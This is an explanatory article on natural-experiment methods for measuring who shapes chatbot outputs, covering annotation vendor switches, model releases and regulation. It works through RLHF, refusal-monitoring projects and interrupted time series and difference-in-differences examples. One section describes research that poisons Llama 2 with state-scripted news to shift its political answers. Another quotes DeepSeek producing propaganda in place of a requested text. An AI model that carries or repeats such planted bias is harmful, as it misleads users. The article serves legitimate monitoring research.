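# Natural experiments for estimating who influences AI behaviour: annotation vendor switches, model releases and new rules

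## How influence reaches an AI system through intermediaries

A natural experiment is a study of cause and effect in which something other than the researcher determines who receives a treatment and when. In the textbook case, the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths in London in 1854 among the customers of two water companies, one of which had moved its intake upriver of the city's sewage. Snow had no part in that move or in which company supplied each customer.

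The same idea can help to show who shapes the answers given by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers do, but a good deal of influence passes through an intermediate step. Annotators rate a model's answers, and the developer trains on the ratings. Newspaper articles are part of the web text from which a model learns. Legislators pass a law, and the developer changes its product to comply. Mediated influence is the effect that a party's preferences or actions have on an AI system's outputs through such a step, which is called the mediator. Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's training with other annotators or other newspapers, so they have to look for dates on which someone else made such a change.

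### How a model comes to behave as it does

The table begins with the training method that OpenAI's researchers described for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The last three rows cover layers that developers add around a trained model. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) counts most of these layers among the ways a developer can influence political answers.

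| Stage | What happens | Who can exert influence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer trains the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, much of it from the web | Anyone who publishes free text in bulk, governments and news outlets included |
| Written demonstrations | Paid workers write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them | The writers, and the staff who instruct them |
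| Preference annotation | Workers compare or rank several of the model's answers to one prompt | The annotators, the annotation vendor that recruits and manages them, and the staff who write the guidelines |
| Reward model | A second model learns from the rankings to give any answer a score | Engineers who decide how to combine raters who disagree |
| Reinforcement learning | The first model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the first model towards high scores | Engineers, and the customers whose prompts serve as practice material |
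| System prompt | The developer puts standing instructions before every conversation | The developer, and businesses that build products on the model |
| Filters | Separate software blocks some requests and some answers | The developer, and governments that oblige it to block certain content |
| Serving software | The app around the model adds features such as memory and web search | Product teams, and publishers whose pages the search brings in |

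The step from annotation to reward model is where a small group of people can have a large effect, so it is worth seeing how it works. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. They then trained the reward model so that

P(labeler prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds; a lead of two points means that a labeler would choose A about 88% of the time. If the labelers reliably favour cautious answers, caution earns points even on prompts that no labeler ever saw, and reinforcement learning then steers the model towards those points. (A penalty for straying too far from the earlier model limits how far this goes.) Some newer methods, such as Direct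 Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons themselves, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for the whole procedure.

### Three explanations for one neutral answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should move money from its police to social services, and the chatbot gives the arguments for both sides but doesn't pick one. Why does it answer this way?

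A developer may influence a model directly by writing a rule for the behaviour it wants and training for it. OpenAI publishes a document on intended behaviour, the Model Spec, which has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists objectivity among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Anthropic has a comparable constitution for its Claude models and may supplement it with guidelines on specific issues. The wording of a rule is still weak evidence about the cause of any given answer, because training may lag behind the Model Spec and can teach behaviour inconsistent with it, as OpenAI concedes.

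Whether an influence is direct depends on whose influence it is. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes regulations that require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. When a Chinese company builds a filter in response, the company influences its chatbot directly, while the government influences the chatbot indirectly, with the company's compliance as the mediator.

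The neutral answer may also come from annotators who rewarded hedging. InstructGPT often hedged. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that this may have happened because the researchers told labelers to reward epistemic humility. The labelers may then have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model may have picked up that preference. This would be a clear example of mediated influence, but the paper does not estimate the effect.

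Better evidence that raters matter comes from a controlled experiment. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers from a common pool, then further trained separate copies of several models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on liberals' ratings produced an emotional awareness score 5.0 percentage points better than training on conservatives' ratings did. Training on women's ratings produced a toxicity score 3.4 points better than training on men's. The models were small and the prompts concerned gender, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for commercial chatbots or for other topics, such as police budgets. The engineers' choices also mattered more than the raters' identity. Keeping the raters' disagreements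 in the data cut toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did.

It is less clear whose preferences the ratings reflect. Coyne points out that annotators sometimes only apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, as when a developer checks annotators against its own "gold" answers. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. If a new vendor's staff had to pass the same test, switching vendors might change very little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people without a settled view will still produce a rating, so the reward model may learn framing effects and random responses. It names political neutrality as one of the topics where this concern applies. New annotators could then shift a model's answers without passing on anyone's political views.

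In the remaining explanation, the public does not influence the AI system, although it can appear to. Suppose months of news coverage treat police funding as an open question. Fewer people tell pollsters that they hold a firm view, and a chatbot that searches the same coverage takes sides less often, but neither change caused the other. This is spurious responsiveness, which means agreement between outputs and a party's preferences that the party did not cause.

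Researchers have tried to measure the same problem in news media. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates how often one outlet repeats a quotation because another outlet used it, rather than just repeating it later. When the station Radio Echo Moscow repeated quotations after Russian state media, it did so because of the state media's use in an estimated 24.7% of cases. The other three quarters would presumably have happened anyway, since Russian outlets cover the same topics and draw on the same sources. Counting every match as influence would therefore have overstated it about fourfold.

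### What the system would have said otherwise

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need the counterfactual, which is how the system would have answered the same question at the same time without the influence. The effect of the influence is the difference between that answer and the real one, but researchers can observe only the real one.

An opinion poll cannot replace the missing answer, because it shows only what the public thinks. Comparing a poll with a model's outputs shows how closely the two match after any influence has taken effect, and a developer's rule, a hedging annotator or shared news sources could each produce the same match. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 contested issues. People on both sides tended to approve of an answer that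 gave each side one short paragraph, with an average gap in approval of less than 5%. A chatbot that declines to choose a side will therefore seem responsive to the public, whatever made it decline. One possible cause is the White House's demand in July 2025 for "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues write that companies reacted to it by tuning their models.

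Disagreement between annotators and a model does not rule out influence either, because annotators may move the model much closer to their own views without bringing it into full agreement.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most thorough attempt to study influence without a dated change. It distinguishes influence through training text from the more familiar kind, which works through regulation and control of the developer. It found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, shared long passages with material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of those documents came from a known government or news domain, so most of the wording had reached the dataset through other sites. Exposure is greater in some smaller languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*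 (2026) puts state media at up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Figures like these show an opportunity for influence but do not measure its effect.

To test the effect of state media, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model, on state-scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the unmodified model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events shifted its answers less. The unmodified model is the counterfactual here, but only for one small open system. The team couldn't make this comparison for commercial models, so it used answers to English prompts as a stand-in. When human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. Some of that gap might arise because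 even Chinese text free of state influence is more favourable to China than English text is. The team also acknowledges that none of its experiments can perfectly reproduce the counterfactual of interest, a real system that never trained on the products of state media control.

If a developer replaces its annotators on a known day and changes nothing else, the system's answers from before the change roughly approximate what its later answers would have been had the annotators stayed the same. The approximation is imperfect because news events between the two periods can also affect the answers. Comparison with a second system that the change could not affect helps correct for this, since the same news can affect both systems.

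### Total, indirect and direct effects

Call the dated change the event. It can reach the outputs by more than one path:

```
                    MEDIATOR
              (annotators' ratings)
                 ^            \
                /              \     indirect effect:
               /                \    by way of the mediator
              /                  v
          EVENT  ------------->  OUTPUT
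   (new annotation vendor)       (share of answers
                                  that take no side)

                direct effect:
              by every other path
```

The total effect is the whole difference the event makes to outputs. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the chosen mediator, and the direct effect is the rest.

Suppose a chatbot declines to take sides in 60 of 100 answers before a change of vendor and in 80 of 100 afterwards, and that the news alone would have brought the figure to 65. The raw change is 20 points, but the total effect of the vendor change is 15. If 10 of those 15 points arose because the new annotators gave different ratings, those 10 are the indirect effect. The other 5 are the direct effect, and they might come from written demonstrations that the new vendor also supplied. The two effects can have opposite signs, so a total near zero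 does not prove that the ratings had no effect. Splitting the total also requires stronger assumptions than estimating it.

A direct effect is any effect that does not pass through the mediator the researcher picked, so choosing another mediator would change the split between direct and indirect effects. It is not the same as direct influence, and it need not involve a developer who wrote a rule. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* illustrates how many mediators there can be. A developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages its model supports and the moderation policies it applies. The paper describes disentangling these mediators as challenging, since outsiders cannot see inside the models.

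### What makes an event useful

An event needs a known date, which should be when users could first encounter the changed behaviour. Annotators' ratings don't affect users until the developer releases a model trained on them. Published rules can also predate the behaviour they describe, since OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months in the future. Starting from a jump in the outputs and searching backwards for an event is risky too. AI Watchman, Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion prompts in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. Refusals returned to their earlier level a week later. The timing is suggestive, but nobody outside OpenAI knows of a corresponding change at the company, and Metaxa and Engler say that such observations cannot prove a causal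 link.

The event should also have happened for a reason unrelated to the outputs under study. For example, a vendor switch made to save money is useful for studying political neutrality. If a developer switches because its chatbot kept taking sides, it has probably also rewritten the guidelines and the system prompt, and would have got more neutral answers even with the old annotators. A subtler problem with the second kind of switch is that companies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the months that follow tend to be more ordinary whether they act or not.

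Finally, there must be a comparison system that the event could not affect, as well as an exposed system that it could. When a chatbot's developer changes annotation vendor, a rival chatbot with its own annotators may serve as the comparison, but one whose developer buys ratings from the same new vendor may not.

Three kinds of event come closest to meeting these conditions. A switch of annotation vendor changes whose judgements train the model and may leave the pretraining text unchanged. The release of a new model version has a public date, but the developer usually changes many things at once. A new law or government order also has a public date and can bind only some developers, though companies often adapt before it takes effect.

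## Recording outputs and measuring a jump in one system

If a company reveals in June that it changed annotation vendors in March, a researcher who saved none of the model's answers before March cannot collect them later. Metaxa and Engler point out that Google's AI-written search summaries disappear when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT conversations held without logging in. Subscribers may keep a history, but it covers only the questions they happened to ask.

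Providers occasionally keep an old version running. In summer 2025 OpenAI still offered an earlier version of its moderation endpoint, a tool that flags harmful text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used it to add a reading for July 2024 to their record. They could date that reading only because the old version's outputs matched ones that earlier researchers had saved.

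Researchers have to start recording outputs before anyone knows what the event will be. Dai, Metaxa and colleagues built one such record, AI Watchman, to track how often models refuse to reproduce text on social issues. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) built another for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* by putting election questions to 12 models almost every day for nearly four months.

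### Setting up the record

The prompts must stay the same throughout. AI Watchman asks each model to repeat a Wikipedia page, so the team froze every page at one revision to prevent edits from changing the prompts. Cen and colleagues had written their questions around Joe Biden and Donald Trump before Biden left the race on 21 July 2024. They added Kamala Harris two days later but kept asking about Biden to continue the older series.

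Questions that the event should not affect are a useful check. Cen and colleagues included some whose answers campaign news should not change, such as a candidate's voting record before 2024, and another 32 from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If those answers jump too, the change is not specific to elections.

Each prompt also needs repeating, because a model can answer the same question differently a minute later. Metaxa and Engler suggest 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, a single query records a refusal rate of either 0% or 100%. Twenty queries estimate the rate with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 11 percentage points, and averaging over 100 such prompts reduces it to about 1 point. Cen and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and still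 saw Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers fluctuate from day to day.

How often to query depends on how long a change might last. AI Watchman's rise in abortion refusals lasted about a week, so a monthly record could have missed it. But more frequent rounds cost more. A round with one query per page cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly rounds for DeepSeek and both OpenAI models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, so repeating each query 20 times would cost more than $220,000 a year. A researcher interested in one event can use far fewer prompts. Fifty prompts, each asked 20 times, make 1,000 queries, less than a third of a single AI Watchman round.

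Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT, while researchers usually query it through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts and collect answers. The app may have its own system prompt, filters and memory of the user. Cen and colleagues chose the API because chatbots limited the number of questions and because earlier chats could influence later answers unless they opened new accounts every day. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model refused it or the moderation endpoint flagged it. But API answers won't reflect changes that a company makes only to its app, so a study of a new ChatGPT system prompt needs answers from ChatGPT itself.

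A model with web search on gives answers closer to what many users see, but any day's news can alter them. Turning search off removes that source of change. The right setting depends on the mediator. A study of annotators can leave search off, but a study of how newspapers influence answers through search results needs it on. Cen and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro with and without search.

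The scoring method also has to stay constant, which is hard when measuring refusals. AI Watchman searches answers for set phrases such as "I can't repeat". GPT-5 refuses in different words from GPT-4.1, so Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases for it. If they had kept the old list, they could have recorded a fall in refusals when only the wording had changed.

A refusal rate can miss other ways a model avoids a request. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April, instead of the page, it produced text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman leaves evasions like this out of its refusal rate. An AI judge could catch them, but the judge's version may change during the study. The safest course is to keep every raw answer with its date and settings, then score them all at the end with one method.

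The two projects made these choices:

| | AI Watchman | 2024 election study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, in English and Chinese | 12,638 questions: 573 about the election in 22 phrasings each, plus 32 unrelated ones |
| Systems | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 12 models, four of them with web search |
| Frequency | Every two weeks in 2025 (every week for the moderation endpoint) | Almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024, with some questions weekly |
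| Queries per prompt in each round | One | One |
| Access | API | API |
| Main measure of change | Share of pages that the model refuses to repeat | Distance of each answer from the average answer to that question |

### AI Watchman and the rise in refusals on Israel

Dai and colleagues took 401 of their topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. For each page, AI Watchman sends the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text. It counts any answer containing a listed phrase or an error code as a refusal. A round took about ten days, so the team began by running one every two weeks. By August 2026 Metaxa and Engler were describing the queries as weekly. AI Watchman labels each answer with the day its batch finished, so the recorded date may be several days after the answer was given.

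GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% on 18 August 2025 to 60% on 1 September. Negotiators were discussing a ceasefire in Gaza at the time, and OpenAI had not announced a change. Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been responding to outside pressure. GPT-4.1's refusals on related geopolitical topics stayed fairly steady, and neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became more restrictive about Israel. A fault affecting the whole monitoring system would probably have changed those results too.

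The evidence is still thin. A topic has at most ten pages, so the rise is at most four pages, and the system queried each page only once per round. GPT-4.1 was also quite inconsistent, refusing 173 pages in some rounds but not in others. When the team ran several prompts 100 times each to follow up the abortion finding, GPT-4.1 refused one page 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. Dai and colleagues report no such reruns for the Israel pages.

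The record is also short and uneven. It lists three rounds for GPT-4.1, on 18 August, 26 August and 1 September. The first, the source of the 20% figure, contains only 2,650 of the usual 3,774 entries. (There are more entries than pages, apparently because one page can serve several topics.) An incomplete round can distort a rate. DeepSeek's English refusal rate rose from 2.5% in a full round to 4.7% in a round with 1,480 entries, yet only seven pages switched between refusal and compliance during the whole study. Most of that apparent jump must have come from which pages were missing. Comparing only the pages that appear in every round would avoid this.

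A rise in refusals also need not reflect a stricter policy on the subject, because GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals, even though from 15 August the system retried such pages with only their first 19,000 characters. Length may not be the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many longer pages without objecting to their length. The retries also make any earlier results hard to compare with later ones. A year later, Metaxa and Engler write only that refusals on Israel "may have substantially increased". AI Watchman has dated a possible change here, but nobody has yet estimated the effect of any event on it.

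### Three jumps in the 2024 election study

Cen and colleagues needed one measure that could cover thousands of different questions. They used software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated how far each day's answer lay from the average answer to the same question over the whole study:

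distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the day's embedding, v is the average, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A distance of 0 means u and v point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles. This measure can show that answers changed, but not how. It can also miss a change that comes exactly halfway through the study, because the answers before and after would be about equally far from the average. Measuring the distance from answers given before the event would avoid that problem.

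The team found lasting shifts in the answers on three dates. A model update explains the jump on 2 October. OpenAI moved the general GPT-4o label from its May version to its August version between 2 and 3 October, and among the models without web search, only GPT-4o showed the jump.

The jump on 3 September is harder to explain. It appeared in several Claude and GPT models, mainly in answers to questions that asked for predictions, and hardly at all in answers about the election process. The changes in wording were small. Before then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically said it was "not possible to accurately predict" the result when asked how men and women would vote. After 3 September, it more often opened with an apology and said it could not predict the result with any certainty.

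Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so a jump in both companies' models on the same day suggests a shared cause. The most obvious candidate is the researchers' own pipeline, the software that sends the questions and stores the answers. Two other details support this explanation. Cen and colleagues were querying Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by dated labels, which are meant to identify a pinned version that the provider promises not to alter. Their requests to Perplexity also went to a differently named model from 3 September, so somebody had probably edited the pipeline around that day.

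GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not show the jump when the team ran them with web search, which used separate software. A change to the models themselves should have appeared in both set-ups, so this is also some evidence that the companies had not altered them. The evidence is weak because the pipeline cut answers off after 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), and many search-equipped answers ended before they reached the point. The same cut-off probably produced another apparent jump in mid-October, when more of GPT-4o's search-equipped answers came back incomplete.

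Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers did not jump on 3 September, which counts somewhat against a fault in the pipeline. But its answers were so variable that a small shift could have gone unnoticed, and a change to the pipeline need not affect every company's models equally. The 37 suspected changes recorded in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggest that providers also alter models without notice. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open, so the jump cannot yet be treated as evidence that either company changed its election policy.

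They found no clear reason either for the 24 September jump, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet became a little more willing to speculate. Asked about the vote by income, it declined to predict on 24 September, then added a day later that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. The full set of answers is public, so other researchers can check whether answers from rival companies' models jumped on the same day. Future projects could make this check easier by logging every edit to their own code. They could also run an open-weight model on their own computers through the same pipeline, since any jump in its answers would come from the pipeline.

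### Estimating the jump with an interrupted time series

Once there is a sound record and an event with a known date, the simplest estimate is the average after the event minus the average before it. That estimate will be wrong if the outputs were already changing. An interrupted time series extends the system's earlier trend past the event and measures the departure from it. The usual equation is

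Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·(t − T)·D_t + error

where Y_t is the outcome in week t, such as the percentage of prompts that a model refuses, and T is the first week after the event.

In an invented example, a chatbot's developer changes annotation vendor and releases the retrained model at the start of week 21, so T = 21. The refusal rate had been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week and would have reached 10.1% in week 21. Instead it reaches 14.1%, then rises by 0.3 points a week.

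| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Where the earlier trend line starts, at week 0 | 8.0% |
| b | Weekly change before the event | 0.1 points |
| D_t | A switch that equals 0 before week T and 1 from week T onwards | 0, then 1 |
| c | Gap between the new line and the old trend in week T | 14.1 − 10.1 = 4.0 points |
| d | Change in the weekly slope after the event | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points |
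| error | Everything else that moves a week's figure up or down | Left out here |

The estimated effect k weeks after week T is c + d·k. It is 4.0 points at first and 4.0 + (0.2 × 9) = 5.8 points nine weeks later:

| Week | Forecast from the old trend | Observed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0% | 10.0% | None yet |
| 21 | 10.1% | 14.1% | 4.0 points |
| 25 | 10.5% | 15.3% | 4.8 points |
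| 30 | 11.0% | 16.8% | 5.8 points |

Simply comparing averages gives a rise of 6.4 points, from 9.05% in weeks 1 to 20 to 15.45% in weeks 21 to 30. But the observed figures are only 4.9 points above the forecast on average. The other 1.5 points come from a trend that began before the new vendor had any influence.

If a researcher overlooks the (t − T) in the last term and writes d·t·D_t instead, the fitted lines are the same, but c becomes the gap extrapolated back to week 0. In this example that gap is −0.2 points, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the event slightly reduced refusals.

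The calculation assumes that the old trend would have continued. If the developer also installed a stricter filter in week 21, the equation would give the same 4.0 points, and we could not tell from this chatbot's record alone how much of that came from the annotators.

### Errors, short records and uncertain dates

Refusal rates in neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, because one news story or passing fault can affect several weeks in a row. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Ordinary formulas assume the weeks are independent, so they overstate the certainty of the estimate. If half of each week's error carries over to the next, 20 weeks provide about as much information on an average as seven independent weeks would. Repeating each prompt more often doesn't solve this, since all the repeats in one week share that week's disturbance. Cen and colleagues warn that their daily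 answers are highly correlated and sometimes identical.

A common remedy is to use Newey–West standard errors, which account for correlation between errors close together in time. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) used them in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, allowing for correlation between errors up to six months apart. Their interrupted time series covered abstracts from 638,937 scientific preprints, with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the event. They studied people's writing rather than an AI system's outputs, but they fitted the same kind of equation and met many of the same problems.

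They had monthly figures from 2015 onwards for most fields. Few records of AI outputs are nearly as long, and even Newey–West errors can be too small when a series is short. The equation has four unknown coefficients, so AI Watchman's three rounds for GPT-4.1 are too few to determine them. A somewhat longer record can still give a poor forecast. If the earlier slope in the invented example is wrong by 0.1 points a week, the forecast for week 30 is wrong by about 2 points, or a third of the estimated effect. The estimate for week 21 is safer because it extrapolates over fewer weeks.

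An effect may also appear gradually. A company may give a new model to a tenth of its users at first, or a monitoring round may start before the release and end after it. If refusals climb over four weeks and then level off, the equation will tend to underestimate the eventual jump and include a rising trend. Extending that trend would wrongly predict that the effect will keep growing. Researchers can leave out the rollout weeks, provided they decide which weeks to drop before looking at the results. Hubarava and Ineichen acknowledge that scientists took up ChatGPT gradually and unevenly, so their sharp break in November 2022 is a simplification.

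A date taken from a company's release notes is safer than one picked from the outputs, because a researcher who tests every week and keeps the one with the largest jump will find a jump even in noise. When nobody knows the date, researchers can use change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method raises an alarm when a monitored score departs from its earlier behaviour, and that its design must balance false alarms against delay. Requiring a change to last also helps. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) requires readings to stay below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more.

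A placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no effect should exist, is worth running even when the event's date is well documented. Hubarava and Ineichen moved the event to earlier dates and often found a change in slope there too, because scientific writing was already drifting. The change in November 2022 was still the largest in 19 of the 20 comparisons they checked. The date therefore looks unusual, but this doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, and they don't claim that it did.

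Their results also show that a change in trend differs from a temporary excess. The word "delve" became much more common in abstracts after ChatGPT's release and then receded. A single straight line fitted to the whole period after the release describes this rise and fall badly. The estimated change in slope for "delve" was slightly negative and not statistically significant, so a reader who looked only at that coefficient might conclude that its use hadn't changed.

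To catch such cases, Hubarava and Ineichen extended the old trend through 2023 and 2024 and averaged the gap between it and the observed figures. The gap was significant in 174 of 304 combinations of a feature and a field. Many words departed from their old trend without a lasting change in slope, while some changes in sentence structure appeared mainly as a change in slope. A vendor switch could also cause a temporary departure if new annotators made a chatbot more cautious and the developer corrected this two months later. The average gap over those two months would show the change, but a slope fitted to the whole year might miss it.

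## Comparing with systems that did not change

An interrupted time series compares a chatbot only with its own past, so its estimate of an event's effect can include the effect of a big news story from the same period. Difference-in-differences reduces this risk by taking the chatbot's change and subtracting the change in a comparison system that was exposed to the same news but not to the event.

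### The two-by-two table

Take the chatbot that declined to take sides in 60 of 100 answers before its developer changed annotation vendor and in 80 of 100 afterwards. Suppose a rival with its own annotators went from 50 to 55 over the same period.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed chatbot | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Rival | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Gap between them | 10 | 25 | **15** |

The estimate is 15 points whether we take the difference between the two changes or between the two gaps. The chatbots' 10-point starting gap doesn't affect the estimate, because a constant gap cancels out.

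To see what the 15 rests on, write E for the exposed system and C for the comparison system, with (1) for an outcome under the event and (0) for an outcome without it. The estimate is

[E_after(1) − E_before(0)] − [C_after(0) − C_before(0)]

Now add and subtract E_after(0), which is how the exposed system would have answered without the event:

[E_after(1) − E_after(0)] + {[E_after(0) − E_before(0)] − [C_after(0) − C_before(0)]}

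The first bracket is the total effect. The curly brackets hold the difference between the changes that the two systems would have gone through anyway. Parallel trends is the assumption that this difference is zero on average:

E_after(0) − E_before(0) = C_after(0) − C_before(0)

In the example, it means the exposed chatbot would have reached 65 with its old annotators. If the chatbot would really have reached 70, the true effect is 10 points and the estimate is 5 points too high.

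The notation contains two more assumptions. Writing E_before(0) assumes that the exposed system had not already begun to change in anticipation of the event. Writing C_after(0) assumes that the event did not affect the rival. If the rival's developer copied the more neutral style and 3 of the rival's 5 points came from copying, the estimate is 3 points too low.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If a rival's refusal rate falls from 30% to 20%, a chatbot that refuses 2% of prompts cannot match that 10-point drop. Its rate could fall by a third, as the rival's did, but assuming equal proportional changes is a different assumption and gives a different estimate. Researchers can limit the problem by picking a comparison system with a similar starting rate and choosing the scale before they see the results.

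### Grok's web answers in autumn 2025

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) provide a real two-by-two table in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked models from four companies to rate a statement's reliability from 0 (completely unreliable) to 100 (fully supported by scientific consensus). The statement begins with accepted ideas about kinship and evolution, then claims that migration and mixing create pressure to preserve "distinct populations". It follows an argument by the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter that mainstream evolutionary biology rejects. They asked for one whole number and no explanation.

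One of the models was Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The team queried it with scripts through the API and by hand through the free web interface:

| Grok 4's mean score | 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 8 to 11 November 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (standard deviation) | 33.2 (30.6) | 71.0 (2.0) | 37.8 |
| API | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0.0 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | **37.8** |

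The API figures come from 20 to 30 runs per condition. Scarso and colleagues don't state how many runs produced the two web means, though their later web rounds included sets of 15. The first mean has a standard deviation of 30.6, so its standard error would be about 8 points with 15 runs and about 14 with five. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the estimate could easily be wrong by 15 points.

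The means also don't show how individual answers changed. Web scores ranged from 10 to 92 in the first round and from 70 to 75 in the second. Grok had sometimes endorsed the statement in the first round, so the main change was that the low scores disappeared.

The team used two other statements as checks: a textbook account of natural selection, and the claim that children inherit the muscles their parents build through exercise. In every round, each model's mean score was 95 to 100 for the first and 0 to 5 for the second, so web Grok had evidently not begun to endorse every statement it was given.

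On 7 November, Musk reposted a message citing xAI insiders about an update to Grok's system prompts. But xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November, in which the company sent a growing share of traffic on its website, X and its mobile apps to preliminary builds of a new model. VentureBeat reported that Grok 4.1 was not yet available through the public API when it launched, so this rollout could have changed the web scores without affecting the API scores. xAI might also have begun routing free users to a different existing model, such as Grok 4 Fast, which scored exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs in late November, close to the web's 71.

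The low spread in the second round is weak evidence against a gradual rollout. If only some traffic had reached the new builds, the web interface should have returned a mixture of old and new answers. But the team used just two accounts per model, and xAI may have put both in the new group.

The estimate of 37.8 points fits all three explanations, because each involves a change to the web service but not to the API. It also can't show on whose behalf xAI acted. Musk may have wanted different answers, or engineers may have been trying to please users and raised the score by accident. If the new builds were responsible, part of the influence may have come from other AI models, because xAI used some as reward models when it trained Grok 4.1. Scarso and colleagues say they don't know why or how the change happened. Their data give its approximate date and size but don't identify any mediated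 influence.

The same subtraction gives an estimate of −66.4 points between late November and mid-February, when Grok 4.1 Fast's web mean fell from 71.7 to 5.5 and its API mean moved from 74.8 to 75.0. Thirteen of the 15 February web answers were a bare 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, so the drop may not mean that the model turned firmly against the pseudo-science. Scarso and colleagues read the zeros as a breakdown, partly because one run answered 40 and then added a 0. But a general breakdown should also have produced zeros for the natural selection statement, and its mean stayed above 95. Whatever the cause, hardly any answer was close to the mean, so a study like this should publish the full spread of scores.

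### Choosing the comparison system

The API was a sensible comparison for web Grok, but it would be useless for many other events. Each kind of comparison removes some changes and leaves others in:

| Comparison | What subtracting it removes | What it leaves in | How the event could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another interface to the same model | Changes to the shared model | Other changes to the exposed interface | The event alters the model itself |
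| A pinned version | Drift in the prompts, pipeline or scoring | Industry-wide change | It can't, if the provider keeps its promise |
| A rival's live model | Industry-wide change, and drift in a shared pipeline | Other changes at the exposed company | Imitation or a shared vendor |
| Topics the event should not touch | Changes to all of the system's answers | Changes limited to the topic under study | Training on one topic alters answers on others |

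Another interface, such as the API, is a suitable comparison for events such as a new system prompt in the app. It is the wrong choice for a vendor switch, because the app and the API may both serve the retrained model. Their answers would then shift together, and subtracting one shift from the other would remove the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

A pinned version with web search off should answer in June as it did in March, apart from random variation. If its score changes, the likely cause is the measurement, such as an updated AI judge or an edited script. Subtracting that change from the change in a live model's score therefore corrects for measurement drift, but not for anything that affects live models across the industry.

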